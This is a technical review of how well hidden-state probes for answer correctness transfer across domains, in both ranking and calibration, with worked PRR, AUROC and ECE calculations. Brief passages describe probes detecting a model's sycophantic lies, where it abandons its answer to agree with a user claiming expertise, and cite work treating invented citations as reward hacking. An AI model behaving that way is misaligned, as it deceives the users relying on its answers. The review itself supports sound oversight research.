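### Five grades of shift

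Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how well frozen probes rank right answers above wrong ones in new domains, which may be partly because they tested the probes differently. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed probing papers from 2024 onwards and found that no two used the same combination of datasets to test transfer, and that 54 percent tested only one kind of shift. Stacey and colleagues built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes with it, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

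Every probe in the main experiments learns from 1,800 graded answers, and only the source of those answers varies. The grading is continuous: a program called AlignScore compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a number for factual consistency. AUROC needs a plain right or wrong, so the researchers use another measure of ranking, the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. One discards the answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average correctness of those that remain. A good ranking makes this average rise quickly. With A for the area under the resulting curve,

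PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

so a perfect ranking gives 1, a random one gives 0, and a ranking worse than random gives a negative number.

For example, a probe might order four answers, from least to most confident, as wrong, right, wrong, right. If the least confident answers are discarded first, the accuracy of those remaining starts at 1/2, then becomes 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.67. A perfect ranking would discard both wrong answers first, giving 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.79. A random ranking averages 0.5. The PRR is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect ranking's gain, which is 0.17 / 0.29, or about 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75, because the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores.

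The probe in the table is a small neural network, of the kind Azaria and Mitchell introduced, that reads a middle layer of Llama. The short-answer column averages results on three question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). The long-answer column averages results on PubmedQA (biomedical research questions) and two sets of news summaries.

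| Grade of shift | Training data when TriviaQA is the test set | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 answers from TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 answers from each of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 answers from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 summaries from each of three datasets | 0.35 | 0.12 |
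| One dataset, different task | 1,800 summaries of chat conversations | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the probe keeps about three-quarters of its PRR when its training data mixes many other datasets, and about half when the shift is larger. With Gemma, PRR falls similarly, from 0.58 to 0.35 and then to between 0.11 and 0.30. These figures come from single training runs and may slightly overstate the probes' performance. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the training five times on a smaller selection of datasets, the average PRR for a different task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the single run.

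The grades do not form a consistent scale of distance. The probe is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones after training on one dataset of the same task than after training on several datasets of a different task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their grades mix several changes, including subject, difficulty, answer length and the variety of the training data.

The probes look worse still when compared with a baseline that needs no training. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. On short answers, ranking by this sequence probability has a PRR of 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. The baseline has no training domain, so these numbers are the same in every row. For Gemma, it beats the middle-layer probe even without any shift. Only one of the 11 trained methods tested beat the baseline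 under any shift. That method scored 0.59 for Llama in the leave-one-out test, and it used the sequence probability as one of its components.

Stacey and colleagues then designed a method that relies on the probe only near its training data. It measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training examples. If the hidden state lies farther out than half of the training examples do, the method uses the sequence probability alone. For Llama's short answers, the combination has a PRR of 0.66 without a shift, 0.61 in the leave-one-out test and 0.57 in the other three. The last figure is the same as the baseline's, so the method is robust under large shifts because it stops using the probe. The method doesn't help with long answers, where the sequence probability ranks no better than chance.

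### Long answers, labels and layers

Answers in the long datasets average 37 words, against two in the short ones. A single score for a long answer has to cover several statements, some of which may be right and others wrong. The labels also cause part of the failure on long answers. When Stacey and colleagues replaced AlignScore with GPT-5 to judge answers against the reference, for both the training and test labels, the PRR on PubmedQA rose from 0.39 to 0.69 without a shift, from 0.04 to 0.31 in the leave-one-out test, and from 0.19 to 0.46 after training on a different task.

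This improvement is hard to interpret because the test labels changed along with the training labels. Probes trained on GPT-5's labels ranked PubmedQA answers no better than chance when AlignScore graded them, even without a shift. The two graders evidently score long answers differently, and a probe may partly learn to predict the scores of the particular grader that labelled its training data. One of the researchers compared pairs of news summaries by hand to see which grader was closer to human judgement. GPT-5 was somewhat closer, but with only 50 pairs the difference could easily be chance. The choice of training labels mattered much less on short answers, where GPT-5's labels raised the PRR measured with AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.56 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.35 to 0.36 after training on a different task.

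Some probe design choices matter much more when the domain changes. Averaged over both models and a selection of datasets, a probe on the middle layer has a PRR of 0.58 without a shift, and one on the last layer has 0.52. When the probes are trained on a different task, their PRRs fall to 0.25 and −0.05. Without a shift, averaging the hidden states over all answer tokens is barely better than using only the last token (0.58 against 0.57), but it is much better when the probe is trained on a different task (0.25 against 0.09). A researcher who compared these designs only on held-out trivia would have little reason to choose the more robust one.

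Middle layers also do better in a much simpler test. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements separates the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly at layer 4 and later. But in layers 4 to 10, it ranks negated versions of these statements almost perfectly backwards (AUROC near 0). The same kind of probe ranks the negated statements well in the middle layers.

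More elaborate probes and more data help little. In ProbeDrift, most architectures with the same input were similarly robust, although some ways of fitting a linear probe did clearly worse. Quadrupling the training data raised the middle-layer probe's PRR from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on a different task.

### Probe directions

A linear probe's weight vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe ranks answers well in a new domain if moving along w leads from wrong answers to right ones there. A simple model makes this precise. Let δ be the average hidden state of right answers in the new domain minus the average for wrong answers, and suppose that both groups scatter around their averages in bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The difference between their scores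 has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is 0.5 if w is perpendicular to δ and below 0.5 if w points partly opposite to δ.

The best linear probe for the new domain is w* = Σ⁻¹δ. If its AUROC is A*, the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ(c × Φ⁻¹(A*)), where c = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw × w*ᵀΣw*)

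The number c is the cosine between the frozen probe and the best probe, with each direction weighted by how much the hidden states vary along it. When the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95, a frozen probe with c = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.79, one with c = 0.2 has 0.63, and one with c = −0.5 has 0.21.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* compares logistic regression probes trained separately on seven datasets, mainly using hidden states from Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes for three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) work on one another's data. The probes for biology questions (BioASQ) and mathematics transfer poorly to other tasks, and probes from other tasks transfer poorly to them. Most pairs of probes have an ordinary cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair is above 0.7. When the researchers restricted each probe to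 a small subset of the hidden state's 3,584 numbers, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of the numbers they used. The hidden states cluster by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with the difference between tasks.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and the ordinary cosine explains only about 35 percent of the variation in how well probes transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. The hidden states of their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in their data lies in fewer than 100. The remaining dimensions add noise to the cosine but hardly affect the ranking. A weighted cosine like c, with the covariance taken over all the test data, explained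 98 percent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The simple model above predicts such a close relationship. However, the weighted cosine cannot forecast transfer to an unlabelled domain, because one of its two probes has to be trained on labelled data from that domain.

A probe can also do worse than chance. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people have false beliefs, and applied them to HaluEval, where each item combines a question, a passage and an answer. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47 depending on the language model, but probes refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The probe that scored 0.18 partly points the wrong way, since an unrelated direction would give an AUROC of about 0.5. In the simple model, 0.18 corresponds to a weighted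 cosine of about −0.4. Cho and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions as essentially orthogonal because their ordinary cosine is only 0.08 in absolute value. With labels from HaluEval, one could reverse the probe's scores and get a useful AUROC of 0.82, though this is still far below 0.99.

Refitting succeeds, so the hidden states must still contain information about correctness that the frozen probe fails to use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern for invented citations, where a general truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.434 and one trained on citations has 0.886. If a frozen probe ranks badly and there are enough target labels, it is therefore better to train a new probe on them than to fit a new mapping to the old one.

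Using a stricter threshold does little to make up for a probe's poor ranking in a new domain. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* tested probes trained on six tasks on answers from a seventh, with a target of accepting at most 30 percent of wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted on average 34 percent of wrong answers and 52 percent of right ones. With the most conservative method for setting the threshold, they accepted 9 percent of wrong answers and 24 percent of right ones. When right and wrong answers have similar scores, a threshold that rejects most of the wrong ones also rejects most of the right ones.

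### Shared directions

Single-domain probes can fail in new domains, but Ying and colleagues argue that there is a direction that works in many domains at once, alongside others that work in only one or a few. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind ranks the others well, but it is poor at detecting sycophantic lies (AUROC around 0.55), where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the domains together ranks well in every one, including the sycophantic lies.

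The researchers also separated the directions shared across domains from those specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed the shared directions, new probes could still separate true from false in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain probably combines both kinds of direction, and nothing in its training data shows which part will transfer.

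This is good evidence that shared directions exist, but it doesn't show that one can find them without labels from the new domain. The successful joint probe was trained on examples from every domain. A probe applied to a new kind of claim would have no examples of it in its training data, like the probe trained without sycophantic lies. The probes transferred well between the five kinds of statement, but that is a fairly mild test. The same language model wrote four of the five sets as short true or false statements, so the sets differ much more in subject than in form.

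Cho and colleagues ran the more relevant test, training probes on three datasets and testing them on a dataset left out of training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, depending on the language model. Training on three datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, including a rise from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They are smaller than the other models and not instruction-tuned, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The averages also leave out HaluEval, where the TruthfulQA probes had tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

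Joint training worked less well in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, where probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted combination of the six other probes, found using labels from the seventh task, also fell short, so at least part of the needed direction lay outside the space those probes span. A more flexible system with 16 small neural networks to select from did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

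In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a probe for Llama-2-7B on exam questions (MMLU). Its AUROC on SWAG, a test of common sense, was 0.547, and adding a second dataset, of reading-comprehension questions, raised it only to 0.548. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu in which training on more than 40 varied datasets gave robust transfer between tasks.

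Joint training probably works when the training set includes something that resembles the target in the relevant way. Cho and colleagues' held-out datasets resemble one another more than arithmetic resembles trivia. The choice of layer may also matter. Cho and colleagues used the best layer for each model, usually near the middle for the larger ones, while the less successful probes for Qwen used the last layer or a layer three-quarters of the way up.

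### Trivia probes and wording

Trivia is a better starting point for training a probe than most single datasets. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes for six language models on TriviaQA. Each probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, and predicts whether the answer will be right. Like Marks and Tegmark's probe, it uses a difference of averages as its direction, but the averages are for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong.

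Probes trained on TriviaQA have an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA itself. They have an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 for the birth years of notable people, and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple sums such as 5 plus 2. But on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, their AUROC is only 0.50 to 0.60. On the other datasets, training on 2,560 TriviaQA questions is enough to match the results from the full training set, while performance on GSM8K stays near chance at every training set size. Probes trained on the narrower datasets transferred less reliably. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA works better because its questions are more varied and so contain fewer patterns specific to one dataset.

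*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment that reduced questions to their names and nouns. Much of the ability to predict correctness survived for factual questions, which suggests that it depends on familiarity with the concepts. It did not survive for GSM1K's grade-school word problems, where success depends on the structure of the problem. If the probe mostly tracks familiarity, that would explain why it carries over from trivia to cities but is of little use for word problems.

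A probe could also transfer well simply because it has learned features of wording that happen to predict correctness in the new domain. A classifier that sees only the text gives a baseline for this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on general-purpose embeddings of the questions, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six language models. Its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71 on questions about cities, lower than the probe's for every model, and 0.34 to 0.53 on simple sums.

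*How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) applies the same idea to the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark. Its baseline is a classifier that uses only the short sequences of letters and words in a statement. On statements comparing two numbers, the baseline is 97 to 99 percent accurate, so a probe that does equally well on them is no evidence that the hidden states represent truth. But the baseline transfers much worse than the probes. After training on the number comparisons, it is 49 percent accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reach 97 percent. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it is 50 percent accurate on negated translations, against 96 to 99 percent for the probes.

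These probes must therefore be using something beyond surface wording. Transfer is more convincing evidence of this than accuracy within a domain, where wording alone can predict the labels well. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, a text-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.78 on the probe's own domain, close to the probe's 0.81. But the statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets are short, simple and uncontroversial, so the probes' success on them shows that transfer is possible under unusually favorable conditions.

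### Distance, variety and length

Differences in how far each probe had to transfer explain much of the conflict between these findings. Ha and Vo keep the language model and the type of probe fixed. Their TriviaQA probe has an AUROC of 0.73 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on SQuAD. On Winogrande, which tests common sense, the TriviaQA probe has an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on Winogrande. The TriviaQA probe therefore keeps most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones on SQuAD but almost none on Winogrande, even though both datasets have short answers and contain a signal that a probe can learn.

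The variety of the training data matters separately from its quantity. In the ProbeDrift results for Llama's short answers, training on nine datasets with 200 examples each gave a PRR of 0.46, while training on 1,800 examples from one dataset of the same task gave 0.26. The varied training set also included datasets closer to the target, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a fixed labeling budget is better spent on a few examples from each of many domains than on a single domain.

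The length of the answers helps explain why a probe can transfer between trivia datasets but fail on research questions. Stacey and colleagues reduced Llama's hidden states to the two dimensions that best predicted correctness in the training data, then measured how well the result ranked new answers. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.54 without a shift and 0.26 in the leave-one-out test. On PubmedQA, it fell from 0.35 to −0.07. The two datasets differ in more than length, and disagreement between graders accounts for some of the gap. But length and disagreement would also affect scientific claims, which usually take at least a sentence to state and which experts may dispute.

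An AI's research claims differ from trivia in subject, form and length, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that a frozen trivia probe will rank them little better than chance. The main reason for optimism is that transfer may improve with model size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent direction across datasets in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. None of the probes discussed here was used on a larger model, and the models that now produce original research are far more capable.

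## Whether the probability scale survives when the ranking does

A frozen probe can still rank right answers above wrong ones in a new domain without giving calibrated probabilities there. If the probabilities also stayed calibrated, they could be used without new labels, which would be very helpful for research claims because grading a single claim can take an expert days. Most tests of transfer report only a ranking measure such as AUROC. The few that also measured calibration suggest that probabilities often stay calibrated when a probe moves from one set of factual questions to another, but usually don't when the kind of task changes.

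### From trivia to other factual questions

Xi and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They fitted probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on the models' answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They used only held-out TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights. They then froze the probes and applied them to three other sets of short factual questions: EntityQuestions (simple questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure), NQ-open (real search queries) and SimpleQA (deliberately hard questions). Each test used 1,000 questions, with 10 sampled answers to each.

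For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE is 0.015 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.014 on EntityQuestions, 0.078 on NQ-open and 0.075 on SimpleQA. The model's stated confidence is far worse calibrated on the three datasets other than TriviaQA, where its ECE ranges from 0.436 to 0.661. An isotonic mapping fitted on trivia reduces the average only to 0.274. The Ministral probe is slightly less well calibrated than the Qwen probe, with an ECE of 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-open.

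The EntityQuestions result is the most surprising, because Qwen3-14B gets only 27 percent of those answers right, compared with 73 percent on TriviaQA. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and the mean score, so the mean score must have fallen too, to between 0.25 and 0.28. The probe's only information about the new accuracy came from the hidden states.

A plausible explanation is that the probe mainly measures the model's familiarity with a question's subject, as Xi and colleagues conclude from other tests. EntityQuestions contains many more questions that the model can't answer, but the old mapping stays valid if the same familiarity corresponds to the same chance of a correct answer in both sets. The mapping broke in the earlier example because famous and obscure facts had the same score, whereas here the score reflects the change in the mix of questions.

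Luck also played a part in how well calibration transferred. For each model, Xi and colleagues examined the 40 probe configurations whose Brier scores on held-out trivia were within 0.005 of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the worst of these had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. These are still much better than the figures for stated confidence, but a researcher with only trivia data could not have known whether a chosen probe would have an ECE of 0.014 or 0.079 on EntityQuestions.

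The SimpleQA ECE of 0.075 is also less impressive than it looks, because the model gets only 6.6 percent of these answers right. The ECE is larger than the accuracy, and the mean score could be as high as 0.14. The probe's Brier score is 0.076, worse than the 0.061 from giving every answer the base rate. Xi and colleagues break down the Brier score and find that miscalibration adds 0.019 to that 0.061, while the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones subtracts only 0.004. Even perfect recalibration would therefore lower the Brier score only to about 0.057. For Ministral, the probe's Brier score is 0.116, about twice the 0.059 from using the base rate. When nearly all answers are wrong, or nearly all are right, a small ECE is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that a probe is useful.

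### From trivia to mathematics

Xi and colleagues also applied the frozen trivia probe for Qwen3-14B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The probe still ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE is 0.398. Its scores are much worse as probabilities than a constant prediction of 94.4 percent, the model's accuracy, which would give a Brier score of 0.053 instead of the probe's 0.236.

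Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got near-chance results when they moved trivia probes to mathematical word problems, but those probes read the hidden state before the model had written anything. This probe may rank better because it reads the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning, when much more evidence about the answer may be available.

On MATH-500, the probe ranks answers better, but the stated confidence is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045 and an AUROC of 0.638. Xi and colleagues point out that its calibration looks good only because the model is nearly always right, so routinely high confidence matches its accuracy. Both figures cover the 70 percent of answers in which the model stated its confidence in a readable format.

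### Whether the base rate explains the failure

Xi and colleagues attribute the failure on MATH-500 to the base rate. The probe learned its scale at an accuracy of 0.73, but the accuracy on MATH-500 is 0.94. The calculation below checks this explanation using their published accuracy, ECE and Brier scores, so its result is inferred rather than measured directly.

One can start by working out the probe's mean score on MATH-500, called μ here. Within each bin of the ECE calculation, the scores are on average either too low or too high. Let U be the contribution to the ECE from bins where they are too low, and O the contribution from bins where they are too high. Then

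U + O = 0.398

U − O = 0.944 − μ

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives μ = 0.546 + 2O. O is at least 0 and at most 0.056, the overall share of wrong answers. The upper limit holds because no score is above 1, so a score can exceed its bin's accuracy by at most the bin's share of wrong answers. The mean score μ is therefore between 0.546 and 0.658.

The mean score expected if only the base rate had changed depends on the probe's mean scores for right and wrong answers on TriviaQA. The probe is almost perfectly calibrated there, so about 1 − p of the answers with score p are wrong. Wrong answers therefore contribute the average of p(1 − p) to the overall mean score. For a calibrated probe, this average equals the Brier score, 0.081. Since 27.1 percent of the answers are wrong, their mean score is 0.081 / 0.271, or about 0.30. Right answers contribute the rest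 of the overall mean, so their mean score is (0.729 − 0.081) / 0.729, or about 0.89.

Pure label shift leaves both of these averages unchanged. At an accuracy of 0.944, the mean score would be

0.944 × 0.89 + 0.056 × 0.30 ≈ 0.86

and the ECE would be 0.944 − 0.86, or about 0.09. So the mean score should have risen from 0.73 to about 0.86, but it fell to 0.66 or less. Right answers now have a mean score of at most 0.658 / 0.944, or about 0.70, compared with 0.89 on trivia. The base rate changed, but something else lowered the scores of right answers and caused most of the error.

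The same calculation for the factual sets shows that pure label shift is a poor description of those changes too.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean score if only the base rate changed | Mean score implied by the results | ECE if only the base rate changed | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.078 |
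| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.34 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.86 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.398 |

As accuracy fell on the three factual sets, the probe's scores fell by more than label shift predicts, so the probe stayed better calibrated than it would have under label shift alone. On MATH-500, scores and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

Knowing the accuracy in a new domain isn't enough to decide whether to apply the odds correction for a new base rate. On EntityQuestions, the correction would change a score of 0.8 to 0.35, although the original scores were already almost perfectly calibrated. On MATH-500 it would help, changing a score of 0.6 to 0.90, but low scores would still be too low, since 0.3 would become only 0.73. Comparing the accuracy with the mean score helps distinguish these cases. On EntityQuestions the two are nearly equal, so there is little average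 error to correct.

A linear probe can keep its ranking but lose its probability scale if the hidden states shift by a constant. Its logit is w·h + b, and training on trivia sets b so that the probabilities are at the right level for trivia. Suppose the hidden states for mathematics differ from those for trivia by a constant vector Δ. Every logit then moves by w·Δ, which changes every probability but leaves the AUROC unchanged. If w·Δ is −1.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.34.

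Such an offset could easily be large, because hidden states differ much more between tasks than between right and wrong answers, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found. Training on trivia alone doesn't penalise a probe whose direction w partly points from one task to another. But a constant offset is probably not the only problem on MATH-500, because the AUROC also fell from 0.948 to 0.864, and a constant offset would leave it unchanged.

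Changing the question format can also affect the scale. Xi and colleagues trained another Qwen3-14B probe on MMLU, which has exam questions with four options, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Accuracy fell only from 84 to 81 percent and AUROC from 0.857 to 0.828, but the ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. By the calculation above, the change in accuracy would account for an ECE of only about 0.02.

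*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) supports the base-rate explanation in a different setting. Its probes use the hidden states of video-language models to predict whether a video has so far shown enough evidence to answer a question. In seven test settings, only 13 to 29 percent of cases were positive, compared with half in the pool used to set the probes' scale. The probes still ranked cases moderately well in these settings (AUROC 0.65 to 0.76), but with the old threshold they were on average 23 percentage points less accurate than with the best threshold. In the five balanced settings, the gap was less than 1 point, and the paper concludes that the loss is entirely a base-rate effect.

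This comparison doesn't isolate the base rate, because the balanced settings were the probing pools. On the external benchmark, 79 percent of the scores were above 0.9. A probe calibrated on a balanced pool has a mean score of 0.5 on that pool, so at most 56 percent of its scores can be above 0.9, and a lower base rate alone would reduce that share. Either the probe was already badly calibrated on the balanced pool, or something besides the base rate changed.

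### Between mathematics and logic

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both ranking and calibration for probes on reasoning tasks. A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before settling on one. The researchers split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model grade the intermediate answer in each piece, and trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of the piece. Tuning the size of these networks reduced many of them to linear probes.

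The table gives AUROC and then ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The datasets are GSM8K (word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (much harder competition problems) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
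| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probability scale carries over between GSM8K and MATH in both directions, but not from either to AIME. A shared subject is not enough for the scale to transfer if the problems become much harder. The failures on AIME are probably overconfidence, given how hard its problems are, although ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

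Good ranking and good calibration can each occur without the other. The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME does (0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE is 0.31, against 0.10 for the AIME probe. The GSM8K probe has an ECE of only 0.10 on KnowLogic but ranks answers there little better than chance, so its scores are roughly right on average but almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

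Zhang and colleagues weighted right and wrong answers differently in the loss to offset their unequal numbers, which complicates the comparison. The weighting changes the base rate that the scores reflect, much as a balanced training set does. For this model, the probes still had an ECE of 0.10 or less on their own datasets, but the weighting may have affected their calibration on other datasets.

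The choice of probe input can also involve a trade-off between ranking and calibration. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets. Raw hidden states were among the best for ranking answers on the training dataset. An input called internal variance ranked answers less well but was relatively well calibrated there, and it lost less of its ranking ability on other datasets. A researcher who chose a probe only by its AUROC on the training dataset would overlook internal variance.

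### The same change in accuracy with different models

If the change in base rate determined how badly a probe's scale fails, models with similar changes in accuracy would have similar errors. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this with three models in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They had each model answer every question 100 times and trained linear probes to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the probe's score and that share.

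| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Brier score on GSM8K, trivia probe | Brier score on GSM8K, GSM8K probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 49% | 93% | 0.138 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 94% | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 96% | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The change in accuracy doesn't determine how well the trivia probe performs. Accuracy rises by similar amounts for both models, 33 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 31 for gpt-oss-20b. Yet the trivia probe fails badly for Qwen3-8B, while for gpt-oss-20b it does slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K.

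The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but poor ranking can't explain Qwen3-8B's score of 0.241. Always predicting the average accuracy π involves no ranking, yet it gives a Brier score of at most π(1 − π), which is 0.060 here. At least 0.18 of Qwen3-8B's score must therefore come from miscalibration, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 0.4 in the predicted probability.

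On SimpleQA, the trivia probes also do worse than always predicting the average accuracy, for all three models. Their Brier scores are between 0.040 and 0.089, while that baseline would score at most 0.019 to 0.038. This agrees with what Xi and colleagues found with different models and a different kind of probe.

The worst results come from probes trained on a dataset where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, which gets 96 percent of GSM8K and 4 percent of SimpleQA right, the probe trained on SimpleQA has a Brier score of 0.853 on GSM8K, and the probe trained on GSM8K has one of 0.863 on SimpleQA. Predicting one dataset's accuracy for every question in the other would give a Brier score of about (0.96 − 0.04)², or 0.84, plus a small amount for the variation between questions, so these probes did no better than that. The probes for the other two models did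 better, with Brier scores between 0.44 and 0.60, which suggests that their predictions moved at least some way towards the new accuracy.

Within mathematics, probes again transferred well between GSM8K and MATH-500. Probes trained on the MATH training problems had Brier scores of 0.032 to 0.041 on GSM8K, close to the 0.029 to 0.038 of probes trained on GSM8K. Transfer to AIME was again difficult. For gpt-oss-20b, the MATH probe's Brier score on AIME was 0.253, compared with 0.097 for a probe trained on older AIME problems.

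Yang and colleagues trained a probe for each model on TriviaQA and GSM8K together, and these probes did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on it alone. The benefit of mixing did not reliably extend to other datasets. On MATH-500, the mixed probe for Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.138, worse than the TriviaQA probe (0.127) and much worse than the GSM8K probe (0.068). For gpt-oss-20b, the mixed probe was also worse than either single-dataset probe on MATH-500, but better than both on the MMLU and GPQA exam questions. A varied training set can give a probe the right probability level for the domains it contains, but the level in a new domain still has to be checked.

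### Probes on AI judges

The most encouraging results outside factual questions come from AI judges, language models that compare two answers and choose the better one. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. They used 4,000 verdicts, half on tasks with a definite right answer, such as mathematics and coding, and half on human preferences between chatbot answers. The probes output a weighted sum cut off at 0 and 1, without a sigmoid, and the training minimises the Brier score directly.

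Radharapu and colleagues then applied the frozen probes to two new benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the probes for six judges had an ECE of 0.048 to 0.135, and each was better calibrated than its judge's stated confidence (0.107 to 0.263). On the easier RewardBench, the probes were underconfident, with an ECE of 0.067 to 0.190, compared with only 0.007 to 0.078 for stated confidence. The judges averaged 67 percent accuracy on JudgeBench and 86 percent on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence was close to their actual accuracy on RewardBench.

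Calibration on JudgeBench was an easy test because the probes ranked verdicts poorly there, with AUROC ranging from 0.52 for the Llama 8B judge to 0.71 for the Qwen 32B judge. If a probe can hardly separate right verdicts from wrong ones, calibrated scores have to stay close to the overall accuracy. The judges' average accuracy was between 58 and 79 percent on the training datasets and 67 percent on JudgeBench. A probe that had learned little more than the typical accuracy in training would look well calibrated on JudgeBench and underconfident on RewardBench, which matches the results.

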